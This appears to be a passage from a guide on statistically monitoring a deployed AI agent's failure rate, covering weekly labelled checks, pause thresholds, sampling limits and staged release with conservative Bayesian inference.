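The first step takes 51 hours of reading. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 93% chance of passing it, and one that fails 5% of the time has about a 5% chance. If the new version fails 20% of the time, it will have affected about 100 users by the time the company finds out.

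The weekly check takes about 17 hours. The table assumes that the labels are ready at the end of each week and that the failure rate changes at the start of a week.

| Failure rate | Chance of a pause each week | Average number of failures before the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 272 |
| 10% | 89% | 281 |
| 20% | 99.9% | 501 |

An agent that still fails only 1% of the time would trigger a needless pause about once every 72 weeks. The company could avoid more of these pauses with a sequential test designed for repeated checks.

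Checking every week limits the damage from a rise in the failure rate and takes no more labels than checking every four weeks. If people labelled 200 runs once every four weeks and the failure rate jumped to 10%, the agent would fail about 1,000 times before the company saw any results. With weekly checks, it would fail 281 times on average. People can also combine the weekly labels into one estimate as long as the agent stays the same. Four failures in 200 labels would give a failure rate of 2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.8% to 5.0%.

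A team that updates its agent each week would need many labels if it started again after every change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes research that lets an assessor still count evidence from before a change, if there are grounds to believe that the change was an improvement. Given how often fixes go wrong, a team should probably do this only for small changes and label at least some new runs each time.

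Salako and Muhammad studied software that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene, which can fail by braking without need or by missing a danger. They found that if the log shows only that a failure occurred, and not which kind, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. Reviewers of agents should therefore note what went wrong in each failed run as well as marking it as a fail.

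Drawing a random sample of all real use can also be hard. Williams and colleagues had models grade about 700,000 replies, sampled at random from a two-week period that began a week after GPT-5.4's release. The sample left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data. It would also have missed failures in the first few days after release. A company in a similar position should say which users its failure rate covers.

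The weekly schedule does not protect against a failure that is unacceptable even once. A failure that happens in one run out of 10,000 would turn up in a weekly sample of 50 about once every 200 weeks. To guard against such a failure, the company needs to check every run, perhaps with software that detects that failure, and increase the agent's use slowly. After 299 clean runs, it could allow 33 more, with about a 90% chance that all of them will be clean. If they are, it could allow 36 more, and so on.

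At that pace, the agent would need about 22 rounds to reach 3,000 clean runs, and its chance of getting there without a failure is only 10%, the same as if the company had allowed all the runs at once. The benefit of small rounds is that the company can stop the agent after the first failure, before a second or third. Salako and Muhammad describe a version of this approach for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping", which combines staged release with conservative Bayesian inference. A strong and well-founded prior would allow larger rounds. Without one, the company has to accept a real chance of at least one failure or prevent it another way, such as requiring a person to approve the action.
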